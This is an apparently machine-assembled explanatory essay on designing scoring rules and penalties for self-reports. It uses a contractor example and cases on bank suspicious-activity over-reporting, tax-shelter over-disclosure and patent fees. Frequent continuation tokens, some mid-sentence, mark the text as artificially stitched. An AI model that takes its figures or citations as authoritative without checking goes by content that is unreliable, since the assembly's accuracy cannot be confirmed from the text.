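The last rule makes sense for comparing software, but in a confession scheme the undefined case comes from innocent people. Suppose a contractor is sure that it kept 19 duties and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it handed in the log late. If an empty report on a clean record scores 1, silence scores 0.7 on average and an admission scores 0.3, so the contractor stays silent. If it scores 0, silence always scores 0, and the contractor does better by admitting something it probably didn't do. A value of 1 is the better choice, although a guilty contractor that stays silent will also receive it whenever the inspection misses its breaches.

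### Why a reporter who cannot tell items apart admits them all

Suppose the contractor has lost its records and knows only that it breached four of the 20 duties, so each duty has a 20 percent chance of being one it breached. Lipton and colleagues prove that a reporter who can't tell which items are more likely to be true maximizes its expected F1 by admitting all of them, whatever the base rate, as long as some are true.

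The proof is short. If the contractor admits *c* duties at random, it can expect *cb* of them to be true, so its expected score is

2*cb* / (*c* + *bn*).

One more admission adds 2*b* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score if it is below 2*b*. It always is, because the score equals 2*b* times *c*/(*c* + *bn*), and that fraction is less than 1. The contractor's expected score is 0.08 from one random admission, 0.22 from five, 0.29 from ten and 0.33 from all 20. F1 gives the blanket confession a low score, but a reporter with no information can't expect a higher one from any other report.

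A reporter with partial information over-admits too. Lipton and colleagues show that a reporter maximizing F1 should admit an item if the item's probability of being true is at least half the best F1 the reporter can achieve. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 50 percent and is usually well below it.

For example, suppose the contractor remembers breaching duties 3 and 8. It also knows it breached two of five other duties, but not which two. If it admits only the breaches it is sure of, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it admits all seven, it scores 8/11, or 0.73, even though three of the admissions are false and it thought each of those five duties was more likely kept than breached. An honest contractor would want to write "two of these five", but the form only allows a yes or no for each duty.

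Lipton and colleagues encountered the problem in practice when they studied a system that labels biomedical articles with subjects from a list of 26,853. If the information needed to recognise a rare label is missing, a system maximizes F1 by attaching that label often. They call this behavior far from desirable.

This happened partly because the researchers calculated F1 for each label and then took the mean, so a rare label counted as much as a common one. An owner with 50 buildings could make the same mistake. Suppose the contractor failed to report an injury at one building and doesn't know which. If the owner scores that duty separately, denying the breach everywhere scores 0 and admitting it everywhere scores 2/51, or 0.04, so the contractor does better by admitting it at all 50 buildings. Suppose instead that the owner pools all duties and buildings, and the contractor has correctly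 admitted 99 other breaches. Leaving out the injury breach then gives an F1 of 0.995, while admitting it everywhere gives 0.80. Pooling removes the incentive for a blanket confession to one rare breach, but the contractor then loses almost nothing by hiding it.

### Weighting recall more heavily

Many assessors would consider an unreported fire hazard worse than an unnecessary inspection. The usual way to express this is the F-beta score:

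(1 + β²) × true admissions / ((1 + β²) × true admissions + β² × omissions + false admissions).

The Fβ score equals precision when β is zero, F1 when β is 1, and recall when β is infinite, as *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) sets out. The paper argues that F1 is rarely the best compromise between precision and recall. According to *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (2024), a β of 2 gives omissions four-fifths of the weight and false admissions one-fifth, and a β of 0.5 reverses these weights.

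With four of 20 duties breached, the contractor's possible reports score as follows.

| Report | β = 0.5 | β = 1 (F1) | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No admissions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blanket confession | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| One true admission | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Two true admissions | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| All four breaches, nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a β of 2, a contractor who has breached four of 20 duties scores the same by admitting all 20 as by accurately naming two of the four. If it has breached ten, the blanket confession scores 0.83, the same as accurately naming eight. A β of 0.5 prevents this, but then the contractor with four breaches earns 0.63 by admitting only the late log. The owner can use β to discourage either blanket or evasive confessions, but discouraging one makes the other more attractive.

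The weight β also changes how sure a reporter needs to be before admitting a failure. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extends the threshold result to every β and shows that the threshold never exceeds 1/(1 + β²). For a β of 2, the limit is 20 percent. If the base rate of failure is also 20 percent, the contractor should admit failing any duty it knows nothing about, however accurate the rest of its report. For a β of 0.5, the limit is 80 percent, and a contractor with a nearly perfect report would not report a failure it considers 70 percent likely.

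### A rule that pays silence and blanket confessions the same

When there are breaches, silence scores 0 and a blanket confession scores more than 0, whatever the value of β. But the two are equally uninformative, so the owner has no reason to reward one more than the other.

Youden's index is a simple measure that treats a blanket confession and silence equally. It is recall minus the share of kept duties that the contractor falsely admits breaching. A blanket confession scores 1 − 1 and silence scores 0 − 0, so both get 0. Van de Bijl and colleagues show that every report made without looking at the evidence scores 0 on average, and the owner doesn't have to assume a base rate. However, the owner has to learn the truth about the whole record to calculate the index, and it is undefined for a contractor with no breaches.

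The V-shaped scoring rule avoids both problems by scoring each duty separately. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true belief maximizes the expected payment. Li, Hartline and colleagues devised it in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) while looking for a way to grade students who mark each other's homework. They wanted the rule with payments in a fixed range that gives a forecaster the most to gain from finding out the truth.

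Under any proper scoring rule, the curve of a truthful forecaster's expected score against the probability they give to an event bends upwards or is straight. Li and colleagues' solution is a V with its lowest point at the base rate. Any such curve can be replaced with two straight lines that join its height at the base rate to its heights at both ends. The lines never run below the curve, so the change gives a forecaster who has learned something at least as high an expected score as before, while the expected score of one who knows only the base rate stays the same.

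Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, interpret a report at the base rate as "I don't know" and score it one half. Correct answers score more when they are surprising, so if breaches are rare, a true admission scores more than a correct denial. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, give the rule for reporters who can answer yes, no or not at all. Let *a* be the owner's assumed base rate of breaches, at most one half, and let *d* = *a* / (2(1 − *a*)). A true admission scores 1, a correct denial ½ + *d*, no answer ½, a false admission ½ − *d*, and a wrong denial 0. At an assumed base rate of 20 percent, *d* is 0.125.

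| Contractor's entry | Duty breached | Duty kept |
|---|---|---|
| Admits a breach | 1 | 0.375 |
| Denies a breach | 0 | 0.625 |
| Gives no answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A contractor who knows only the base rate has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 for an admission and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 for a denial. Guessing either way therefore earns no more than leaving the entry blank. Over the 20 duties, four of which were breached, the reports compare as follows:

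| Report | F1 | Youden's index | V-shaped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers, or all denials | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Blanket confession | 0.33 | 0 | 10 |
| Admits the late log, denies the rest | 0.40 | 0.25 | 11 |
| Admits the log and the filters, denies the rest | 0.67 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Admits ten duties, including all four breaches | 0.57 | 0.63 | 12.5 |
| Admits the four breaches, denies the rest | 1 | 1 | 14 |

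F1 ranks the partial confession above the padded list of ten, but the V-shaped rule ranks the list slightly higher because it deducts a full point for an omission and only a quarter of a point for a false admission. The V-shaped rule suits an owner who must not miss a false signature for an alarm test, provided that inspecting ten duties is cheap.

An admission is also weaker evidence under this rule than it appears. A contractor does best to admit breaching a duty whenever it thinks a breach is more likely than the base rate, so a "yes" can reflect anything from 21 percent confidence to certainty. The owner should treat each admission as a reason to inspect, not as proof.

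An admitted breach earns 0.375 points more than a correctly denied one, so the points do not measure good conduct either. A fully accurate report earns 12.5 points if the contractor committed no breaches, 14 if it committed four and 16.25 if it committed ten. If the owner converts points into money, the penalty that remains for each breach must exceed the value of 0.375 points. Otherwise the contractor can profit by breaching duties and confessing.

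A contractor's caution can also distort the report. A contractor with a 25 percent suspicion expects 0.53 from admitting it but might get only 0.375, while a blank entry pays 0.5 for certain. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, prove that a rule that keeps people truthful at every degree of risk aversion can reveal little more than whether they think an event is more or less likely than one half. A rule centred on 20 percent therefore cannot keep everyone truthful. The owner can adjust the payments if the contractor's degree of caution is known, or let points buy chances of winning a fixed prize. The problem is probably small when each of 20 duties carries a modest sum.

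### When the assumed base rate is wrong

A blanket confession and a blank report score the same only at the breach rate the owner assumed. Suppose the owner sets the scores for a rate of 20 percent, but the true rate is 30 percent, or six of 20 duties. A blanket confession now averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.375 = 0.5625 points per duty, compared with 0.5 for a blank entry. Over the whole contract, the blanket confession earns 11.25 points and the blank report earns 10. A partial confession that names two of the six breaches and denies the rest earns 10.75, which is also less than the blanket confession. An accurate report earns 14.75.

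If the true rate is 10 percent, the advantage passes to the contractor who denies everything. That contractor scores 11.25 and the blanket confession 8.75. In general, a blanket confession at a true base rate of *b* beats a blank entry by

(*b* − *a*) / (2(1 − *a*))

per item, where *a* is the assumed rate.

An owner can estimate the rate from past inspections. Li and colleagues show that the rule requires only this average, not the full range of beliefs forecasters might hold, and that estimating it from a sample only slightly weakens the incentive to find out the truth. But in their model the forecaster and principal start with the same belief, whereas a contractor usually knows whether its own record is worse than average. Even if 20 percent is the correct average across all contractors, one with ten breaches earns 13.75 points from a blanket confession and 10 from silence. An accurate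 report would earn 16.25, so honesty still scores highest, but the extra 2.5 points may not be worth the work of going through the records.

The owner could make this worse by refusing to let any score fall below the level for silence. Suppose a contractor thinks it has either two breaches or six, with equal probability. A blanket confession earns 8.75 points in the first case and 11.25 in the second, so it averages 10, the same as silence. If the owner raises every score below 10 to 10, the average rises to 10.625, and the contractor can gain but not lose by confessing to everything. Subtracting 10 from everybody's score is harmless, but the owner has to let bad reports score lower than silence.

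An owner who doesn't know the base rate can use the quadratic rule instead. The contractor states a probability of breach for each duty, and the owner pays 1 minus the square of the error. A contractor who states 20 percent for a duty they kept earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. The rule is proper for any base rate as long as the contractor cares only about the average payment. If four of 20 duties were breached, a contractor who states 100 percent for every duty earns 4 points, while one who states 20 percent for every duty earns 16.8.

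The quadratic rule gives a contractor with poor records little incentive to check them. If checking would only move its estimate for a duty from 20 percent to either 10 or 30, it would add an average of 0.01 to the score under the quadratic rule and 0.0625 under the V-shaped rule. Li and colleagues find that the quadratic rule can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule for a known base rate, but that no rule designed without knowing the base rate does much better in the worst case. Stating zero for every duty also earns 16 of 20 points when breaches are rare, so a guilty contractor loses fairly few points by staying silent. An owner with a few years of inspection records should prefer the V-shaped rule.

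### Weighting duties by gravity

So far the late log has counted as much as the false signatures for fire alarm tests. The owner can correct this by multiplying each duty's score by a weight before adding the scores, as Lu and colleagues do. The sum is still a proper scoring rule because each weight scales every payment for its duty by the same factor.

Suppose the fire alarm and injury duties each count six times and the other 18 count once. The contractor breached both of these safety duties and the two minor ones.

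| Report | Equal weights | Safety duties count six times |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the four breaches, denies the rest | 14 | 24 |
| Blanket confession | 10 | 20 |
| No answers | 10 | 15 |
| Admits the log and the filters, denies the rest | 12 | 12 |
| Admits the late log, denies the rest | 11 | 11 |

With equal weights, the contractor gains two points over silence by admitting the log and the filters while denying the serious breaches. With the safety weights, it loses three points because the false denials lose more than the minor admissions gain, which is what the owner wants.

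The blanket confession does well here because the four breached duties carry 14 of the 30 units of weight, or 47 percent. A contractor with no information would still expect 15 points from it, if each duty's base rate is right. But when a few duties carry heavy weights, the outcome depends on those few, and a contractor that knows it breached them can earn a lot by confessing to everything. The accurate report stays four points ahead whatever the weights on the breached duties, because that gap comes entirely from the 16 duties the contractor kept.

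Weighting a duty more heavily raises the stakes without changing how sure the contractor has to be before admitting a breach. It will admit a fire safety breach when the probability is above 20 percent, whether the duty counts once or six times. An owner who wants to hear weaker suspicions about fire safety has to assume a lower base rate for that duty. If the owner assumes 5 percent, any suspicion above 5 percent is worth admitting. But if contractors actually breach the duty 20 percent of the time, a contractor with no information earns 0.58 on average by admitting it and 0.5 by leaving it blank. Everybody would then admit it, and the owner would learn nothing from the admission.

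When a forecaster's effort is likely to settle only one of many questions, adding up separate scores spreads the reward thinly. Li and colleagues show that it can be far better to let the forecaster choose one question and score only that. This works for students marking homework, where any sign of careful reading is enough. But a contractor given the same choice would pick the late log. An owner who wants to know about every breach has to score every duty, even if that weakens the incentive to investigate.

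Where a breach has a measurable cost, the owner can base the weights on it. Otherwise the weights are a matter of judgement, and the owner can infer them from experts' past decisions. Lu and colleagues did this for 516 student reviews of algorithms homework, fitting a separate proper scoring rule to each point a review might raise so that the total came close to the instructor's mark. Under the fitted rules, being right or wrong about whether the solution was correct made a large difference to a review's score, while being right or wrong about its clarity made almost none. The fitted scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's marks, compared with 0.29 for a plain average of V-shaped scores. Part of that improvement comes from fitting the whole rule and not just the weights. An owner who copies the method also copies the experts' oversights, so if past inspectors rarely cared about unreported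 injuries, contractors will be able to leave injuries out with little effect on their scores.

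## Setting the charge for false admissions and for omissions

Under F1, the penalty for a false admission depends on the rest of the report, and a contractor with no records does best to admit everything. The owner of the office building can avoid this by setting three separate amounts for each duty: a reward *a* for a true admission, a charge *c* for a false one and a charge *d* for an omission. A correct denial earns nothing. The owner must then decide how large each amount should be. US law penalizes banks and taxpayers for reporting too little but has mostly not penalized them for reporting too much, and officials in both fields have complained of useless reports.

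### How sure a reporter has to be

Suppose the contractor thinks it breached a duty with probability *p*. An admission earns *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and silence loses *pd*. The contractor does better to admit the breach when

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*c* > −*pd*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*a* + *c* + *d*).

Let the reward be 1 and the charge for an omission 2. If the charge for a false admission, *c*, is zero, the threshold is also zero, and the contractor admits breaching every duty that it isn't certain it kept. If *c* is 0.75, the threshold is 0.75/3.75, or 20 percent, which is also the base rate. A contractor that knows only the base rate therefore prefers a blanket confession to silence whenever *c* is below 0.75. The table shows what each report earns when the contractor has breached four of the 20 duties and the owner later learns the truth about all of them.

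| Charge for a false admission | Threshold | Admits all four breaches | Admits the log and the filters | Blanket confession | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4 | −2 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 4 | −2 | −8 | −8 |
| 2 | 40% | 4 | −2 | −28 | −8 |

A charge of 0.25 is enough to make an accurate report score better than a blanket confession, but a blanket confession still scores better than a partial one. A charge of 2 heavily penalizes blanket confessions, but it also deters a contractor from confessing when it thinks there is a 35 percent chance that it failed to report a worker's injury.

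The owner can choose the threshold by comparing the cost of an inspection with the value of what it might find. If inspecting the fire alarm records costs 100 euros and catching a false signature is worth 1,000, an inspection pays whenever the probability of a breach is above 10 percent. The owner should want to hear every suspicion above that level and none below it. To get a threshold of *t*, the owner sets

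*c* = *t*(*a* + *d*) / (1 − *t*),

which comes to 0.33 for the alarms. If checking the log costs 20 euros and catching a late one is worth 40, the threshold should be 50 percent and the charge 3.

The 10 percent threshold for the alarms is below the base rate, so every contractor without records will admit that breach, as under the V-shaped rule. But an owner who gains from inspecting whenever the chance of a breach is above 10 percent should already be inspecting the alarm records, whatever the contractor reports.

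### When the owner may never find the omission

The owner can charge only for omissions that it discovers. If it discovers an omitted breach with probability *q*, silence loses *pqd* on average, and the threshold becomes

*c* / (*a* + *c* + *qd*).

If *c* stays at 0.75 and the owner discovers a quarter of omitted breaches, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent. It rises further for breaches that are easy to hide. The owner always notices a late log, so the threshold for that duty stays at 20 percent. A false signature leaves the paperwork in order, and if the owner has only a 5 percent chance of discovering it, the contractor has to be 41 percent sure of the breach before an admission is worthwhile.

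The owner could correct this by dividing the charge by the chance of discovery, which raises the charge for hiding a false signature from 2 to 40. But the contractor may be unable to pay that much, and the 5 percent chance of discovery is a guess. If the true chance is 50 percent, the threshold falls to about 3 percent and the contractor admits nearly everything.

A reward is more dependable because the contractor receives it whether or not the owner would have found the breach. At a 5 percent chance of discovery, adding 1 to the reward moves the threshold as much as adding 20 to the charge for an omission. As under the V-shaped rule, the penalty that remains for each breach must then exceed the reward.

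In many schemes a true admission costs the reporter money, so *a* is negative. If *a* + *qd* is also negative, the contractor will not admit even a breach it is certain of. Kaplow and Shavell's model has the same condition, with guilty people confessing only if confessing costs no more than the sanction they expect.

The owner has to check admissions as well. Suppose it checks a share *r* of them and pays the reward *a* for the rest without checking. If the charge for a false admission is *c*, a false admission earns (1 − *r*)*a* − *rc* on average. With a reward of 1 and half of all admissions checked, the charge has to exceed 1, or the contractor can profit by admitting breaches it knows it did not commit. If the owner checks only one admission in ten, the charge has to exceed 9.

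### Banks that report every transaction

Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering. These reports are about the bank's customers rather than the bank itself, but the bank's incentives resemble those of a self-reporting contractor who is charged for omissions and not for false admissions. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) worked out what happens when the government raises the fine for failing to report.

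The model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single transaction that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether it is illicit. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

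For example, suppose that ten in every 100 transactions are laundering. Monitoring raises an alert for eight of those ten and for 18 of the 90 legitimate transactions. The chance of laundering is therefore 31 percent when there is an alert and 2.7 percent when there is not. Monitoring costs 50 dollars per transaction and filing a report costs 100. The government has a 5 percent chance of uncovering laundering that the bank did not report.

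If the fine is below 19,000 dollars, the bank saves money by not monitoring. Between 19,000 and 74,000 dollars, it monitors and reports only the 26 transactions with alerts, as the government would like. Above 74,000 dollars, it reports all 100 transactions, because even with a 2.7 percent chance of laundering, filing a report costs less than the expected fine for not filing (74,000 × 0.027 × 0.05 ≈ 100).

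In the model, the government investigates harder when laundering is more likely. With selective reports, it has a 57 percent chance of uncovering laundering in a reported transaction and catches between four and five of the ten cases. When the bank reports everything, the government has to spread its effort evenly and catches fewer than two, the same number as if the bank reported nothing.

In the model, fines should also fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, and this already raises the expected fine for not reporting. If the fine itself stays the same or rises, banks may start reporting everything. Takáts argues that the US made this mistake after the September 2001 attacks, when it increased both investigations and fines.

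The figures he collected are consistent with this. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, fined firms $0.1 million for reporting failures in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered barely changed. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

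These are a few national totals over less than a decade, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his remedies as suggestions. One is to lower the fines. Another is a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period. He also proposes charging banks for every report, because each extra report makes the others less informative.

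A fee on each report can make a bank report selectively when no fine alone would. Suppose software cuts the cost of filing from 100 dollars to 10. With a fine below 12,000 dollars, the bank doesn't monitor and so cannot report. Above 12,000, it monitors and reports everything, because filing costs so little. Adding a fee of 9 dollars per report restores a narrow range of fines that produce selective reports. The government could return the fees to the industry, since their purpose is to change what banks report. Some banks would still lose money, because filing is concentrated. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), ten institutions filed about 45 percent of that year's reports.

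### Evidence from Italy and recent US filings

To reduce useless reports, Italy began asking banks in 2009 to judge for themselves which transactions were suspicious, instead of relying on standard criteria. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) finds that banks filed more reports relative to their volume of business in the years that followed. Italy's financial intelligence unit dismissed 7.5 percent of the reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7 percent in 2009. It left 8 percent of the reports it received unanalysed in 2008 and 37 percent in 2011. The paper concludes that Italian bankers probably were crying wolf, since the law punished them severely for missing laundering and not at all for reporting too much.

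However, the dismissal rate then fell to 4.0 percent in 2011, lower than before the reform, while banks kept reporting more. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues credit a new computer system at the intelligence unit. That would explain how the unit cleared its backlog, but faster processing does not make baseless reports valid. Their measure of how much evidence banks required before reporting is also calculated from the number of reports, so it was bound to fall as reports increased. They cite an earlier Italian study that found reports had become more informative, and Dutch evidence of less over-reporting. Their data also reflect a change in the reporting rules rather than a rise in fines, so they don't test Takáts's main prediction directly.

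US financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts the total for banks, savings associations and credit unions at 2.19 million in calendar year 2025.

Many of these reports are useful. By FinCEN's count, the FBI arrested 5,957 people in fiscal 2025 who were connected to a suspicious activity report or to an automatic report on a large cash transaction. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, found a report of some kind on the main suspect in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a report. Investigators who already have a suspect can search millions of reports for a name, and needless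 reports do them little harm. Finding a new suspect among millions of reports is much harder, and Takáts's model covers only that use.

US regulators are moving towards one of his remedies. In April 2026 FinCEN and other agencies proposed to act against a bank with a properly designed programme only for "significant or systemic" failures, and the Federal Reserve proposed the same in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). This would lower the expected penalty for failing to report, but banks would still face no penalty for needless reports.

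The proposal may not change banks' behavior much. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director described a similar policy in 2014, and Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't change the reporting requirements. FinCEN also continues to impose large fines. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under these laws.

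### Taxpayers who disclose too much

Taxpayers who disclose tax shelters report on themselves. An abusive tax shelter is a complex transaction that produces tax benefits Congress never intended but may look like ordinary business. Since 2000, taxpayers and their advisers have had to send the IRS a statement describing any transaction with certain warning signs. *Overcoming Overdisclosure* (Blank, 2009) examines why so many of these statements concerned innocent transactions.

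Taxpayers must disclose any scheme that the IRS has named as abusive (34 by 2009). They must also disclose schemes that the IRS only suspects, deals that an adviser sold under a promise of secrecy or with a refund guarantee, and very large losses. The duty extends to anything "substantially similar" to a named or suspected scheme, and the regulations require a broad reading of this phrase in favour of disclosure.

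Under penalties Congress introduced in 2004, a corporation that failed to disclose a named scheme owed 200,000 dollars, even if it had paid the right amount of tax. A corporation that disclosed an innocent transaction lost only the time it took to write the statement. A taxpayer who was unsure could file a "protective" statement, which required the same details as any other and gave the same protection from penalties.

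The threshold formula shows why so many filed. Suppose a statement costs 2,000 dollars to prepare and the IRS is certain to notice an undisclosed scheme. Filing then pays whenever the transaction has more than a 1 percent chance of counting as a named scheme.

Before 2004 the IRS often received only hundreds of statements a year nationwide. For the tax years 2005 and 2006, New York State alone received more than 28,000 copies. One notice about an abusive type of swap prompted tens of thousands of needless statements about ordinary swaps before the IRS corrected it four years later. An advisory council reported in 2006 that statements were stacked unprocessed in an office in Utah.

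Blank attributes the flood to two kinds of taxpayer. Cautious taxpayers disclose innocent transactions to avoid penalties. Aggressive ones can disclose a real shelter among many innocent deals and hope nobody notices it. Disclosure also starts the IRS's time limit for challenging the shelter, which may be as short as three years. Blank has good evidence of cautious over-disclosure, including statements by officials and tax lawyers. His account of aggressive over-disclosure rests mostly on an argument about incentives, and he acknowledges that the motives behind needless disclosures are often unknown.

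Takáts would lower the fines for silence, but Blank rejects abolishing penalties for nondisclosure because taxpayers disclosed so little without them. He would instead add a penalty for some needless disclosures. Whenever the IRS named a new scheme, it would also publish an "angel list" of similar but clearly innocent transactions, and anyone who disclosed one of these would pay the penalty, whatever their motive. Blank takes the idea from California, which fines people who repeatedly call 911 without an emergency.

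A taxpayer who could not tell whether a transaction was on the list could ask the IRS for a ruling first and avoid the penalty. Blank also wants companies to attach any description of the deal they had already written for their chief executive, board or investors. A company would find it harder to obscure a deal's purpose in a document written for people who needed to understand the deal.

The penalty is fair because it applies only to transactions that the IRS has already told people not to disclose. A list without a penalty might not be enough, because the IRS kept receiving statements about ordinary equity swaps after it exempted them in 2006. But the penalty would not stop an aggressive taxpayer from padding its disclosures with innocent transactions that are missing from the list. The owner of the office building could treat trivial lapses the same way, for example by announcing that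 a log one day late is not a breach and charging the contractor for admitting one.

Blank and Glogower (2021), in *The Trouble with Targeting Tax Shelters*, argue that rules aimed at particular transactions risk being too broad or too narrow, and that wealthy taxpayers can move to schemes that no IRS notice describes. That year the Supreme Court made the notices easier to challenge by letting an adviser sue over one before paying any penalty. Blank and Glogower propose additional rules based on a taxpayer's income or wealth, such as higher penalties for underpaid tax and more time for the IRS to claim it. A higher penalty for underpayment gives a cautious taxpayer no new reason to file needless statements. However, they also suggest that wealthy taxpayers should report more information, which could encourage needless statements again unless the IRS specifies exactly what to report.

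### Charging for the length of a report

An assessor can also charge for the number of admissions, without deciding which are false. US patent applicants must tell the Patent and Trademark Office about any earlier inventions or publications they know of that could count against their application. They can lose the patent if they deliberately leave one out, while listing irrelevant ones used to be free. Since January 2025, the office has charged a total of $200 for listing more than 50 items, $500 for more than 100 and $800 for more than 200.

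The fee is easy to administer because the office only has to count the items. But 800 dollars is very little compared with the value of many patents, and items beyond the 201st are free. An applicant with 60 relevant documents also pays the same fee as one with 60 irrelevant ones.

The owner of the office building could charge a fee *f* for every admission, true or false. The threshold then becomes

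(*c* + *f*) / (*a* + *c* + *qd*).

If false admissions carry no other charge and the owner discovers every omission, a fee of 0.6 per admission sets the threshold at 20 percent at the earlier prices. A contractor who accurately admits four breaches then loses 2.4 of its reward of 4 to the fee. The owner can avoid this by refunding the fee for each admission that proves true. The fee then works as a charge for false admissions and must rise to 0.75 to keep the threshold at 20 percent. A fee on every admission is therefore most useful when the owner cannot afford to check them.

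### Honest doubt and stated probabilities

The main objection to charging for false admissions is that it punishes people who are honestly unsure. Suppose the contractor's site manager has left, and the contractor thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the manager signed for alarm tests nobody carried out. If the threshold for admitting is 20 percent, the contractor does better to keep quiet. If it admits the breach anyway and the tests turn out to have been done, it pays the charge even though it was candid. Other contractors will notice, and may stop volunteering anything they cannot prove.

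Setting the threshold by the cost of inspections is a partial answer, because a suspicion below it is not worth an inspection. But the owner may still want to know whether the probability is 15 percent or 1 percent, because several weak suspicions about the same site manager could together justify a visit. The banks in Takáts's model face the same limitation. A short report cannot convey how strongly a bank suspects a transaction, so the government cannot tell a 3 percent chance of laundering from a 31 percent chance.

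The owner could instead let the contractor state the probability that it breached each duty and charge it according to the square of the error, as in the quadratic rule. The threshold formula shows why the contractor does best by stating its true belief. Suppose the owner offers no reward, charges *t* for a false admission and charges 1 − *t* for an omission. The threshold is then *t*. Suppose also that the contractor states a probability *s*, and the owner picks *t* at random between 0 and 1 and treats the statement as an admission if *s* is above *t*. On average the contractor pays *s*²/2 if it kept the duty and (1 − *s*)²/2 if it breached it, which is half the usual charge under the quadratic rule. Stating *s* in effect answers a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold, and the contractor's true belief gives the best answer to each.

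If the largest possible charge is 1,000 euros per duty, a contractor who states a 15 percent chance of breach pays 22.50 euros if it kept the duty, whereas a full admission would have led to a charge of 1,000 euros. Honest doubt that proves unfounded therefore leads to only a small charge. A contractor who knows only that the base rate is 20 percent does best to state 20 percent for every duty, which shows the owner that it has no specific information.

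The doubtful contractor gains little by speaking up, though. Its average charge is 127.50 euros, compared with 150 for a flat denial, and if it did breach the duty, it pays 722.50 euros despite having warned the owner. The owner may need to reward any warning that leads it to a real breach, but if that reward is large and costs nothing to claim, contractors will warn about everything.

The quadratic rule also requires the owner to find out whether each duty was breached. If the owner inspects only duties with a stated probability above 10 percent, a contractor who is certain of a breach can state 5 percent and pay nothing. The owner doesn't need to know what the contractor really believed, which is an advantage in cases like Takáts's, where nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew.

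To prevent this, the owner has to inspect some low-probability duties at random. If it inspects one in ten and multiplies the charge by ten, the contractor's average charge stays the same. But a contractor who honestly stated 5 percent and was unlucky could then owe about 9,000 euros for a single duty. Cautious contractors would state higher probabilities to protect themselves, and the owner would again receive exaggerated reports.

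A contractor can also pretend to be unsure. If it knows that its manager falsified the signatures, it might put the probability at 40 percent and call the matter unclear. It would pay 360 euros if the owner found out and nothing otherwise, whereas a full admission might expose it to other claims. A bare probability also lacks the dates, names and amounts that make an admission useful.

The owner could therefore accept stated probabilities only for doubts that the contractor can explain. The form would have one section for admissions, which would need full details and carry a charge if false, and another for suspicions. For each suspicion, the contractor would have to state a probability, explain why it does not know, and name a record or person that could settle the matter. The doubtful contractor could write "15 percent; the site manager has left; the alarm panel keeps its own log of tests".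 A contractor that wanted to enter all 20 duties as suspicions would have to name a source for each, which the owner could then check.

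## Making the specific admission cheaper than a vague or partial one

The owner of the office building now has a form for admissions and suspicions, and a set of charges for false entries and omissions. A guilty contractor could fill in the form honestly, stay silent, apologise in general terms or admit only two of its four breaches, and it will probably do whatever costs it least. The owner should therefore work out what each option would cost the contractor before announcing any terms.

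### Silence, a vague admission and a full one

Suppose the contractor's breaches carry a sanction of 100, the owner has a 0.3 probability of discovering them, and a full admission costs 28. Silence costs an average of 30 (0.3 × 100), so a contractor that cares only about the average cost will confess, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

Now suppose the owner also accepts "mistakes were made" for a charge of 10, and promises in return not to pursue anything else that happened under the contract. Every guilty contractor with this record will choose the apology, because it ends the matter for 10. The contractor is paying for immunity, and the apology provides as much of it as a full admission at about a third of the price. The fact that the apology admits less therefore doesn't justify the lower charge.

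The owner can fix this by limiting immunity to the acts the contractor names. The apology includes no specific acts, so the contractor pays 10 and the owner can still pursue every breach. If the 10 counts towards a later sanction, the contractor pays the remaining 90 on discovery, and the apology costs an average of 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37.

| What the contractor does | Immunity for everything | Immunity for named acts only |
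|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 30 | 30 |
| Makes a vague admission | 10 | 37 |
| Makes a full admission | 28 | 28 |

With immunity limited in this way, any positive charge for an apology makes it worse than silence. An apology charged at *v* costs *v* + 0.3(100 − *v*) = 30 + 0.7*v*, while silence costs 30. A free apology costs the same as silence, so the owner can accept one as a courtesy without undermining the scheme, provided it doesn't make anyone less inclined to inspect. If an apology charged at 10 lowered the probability of discovery below 0.2, it would again cost less than a full admission.

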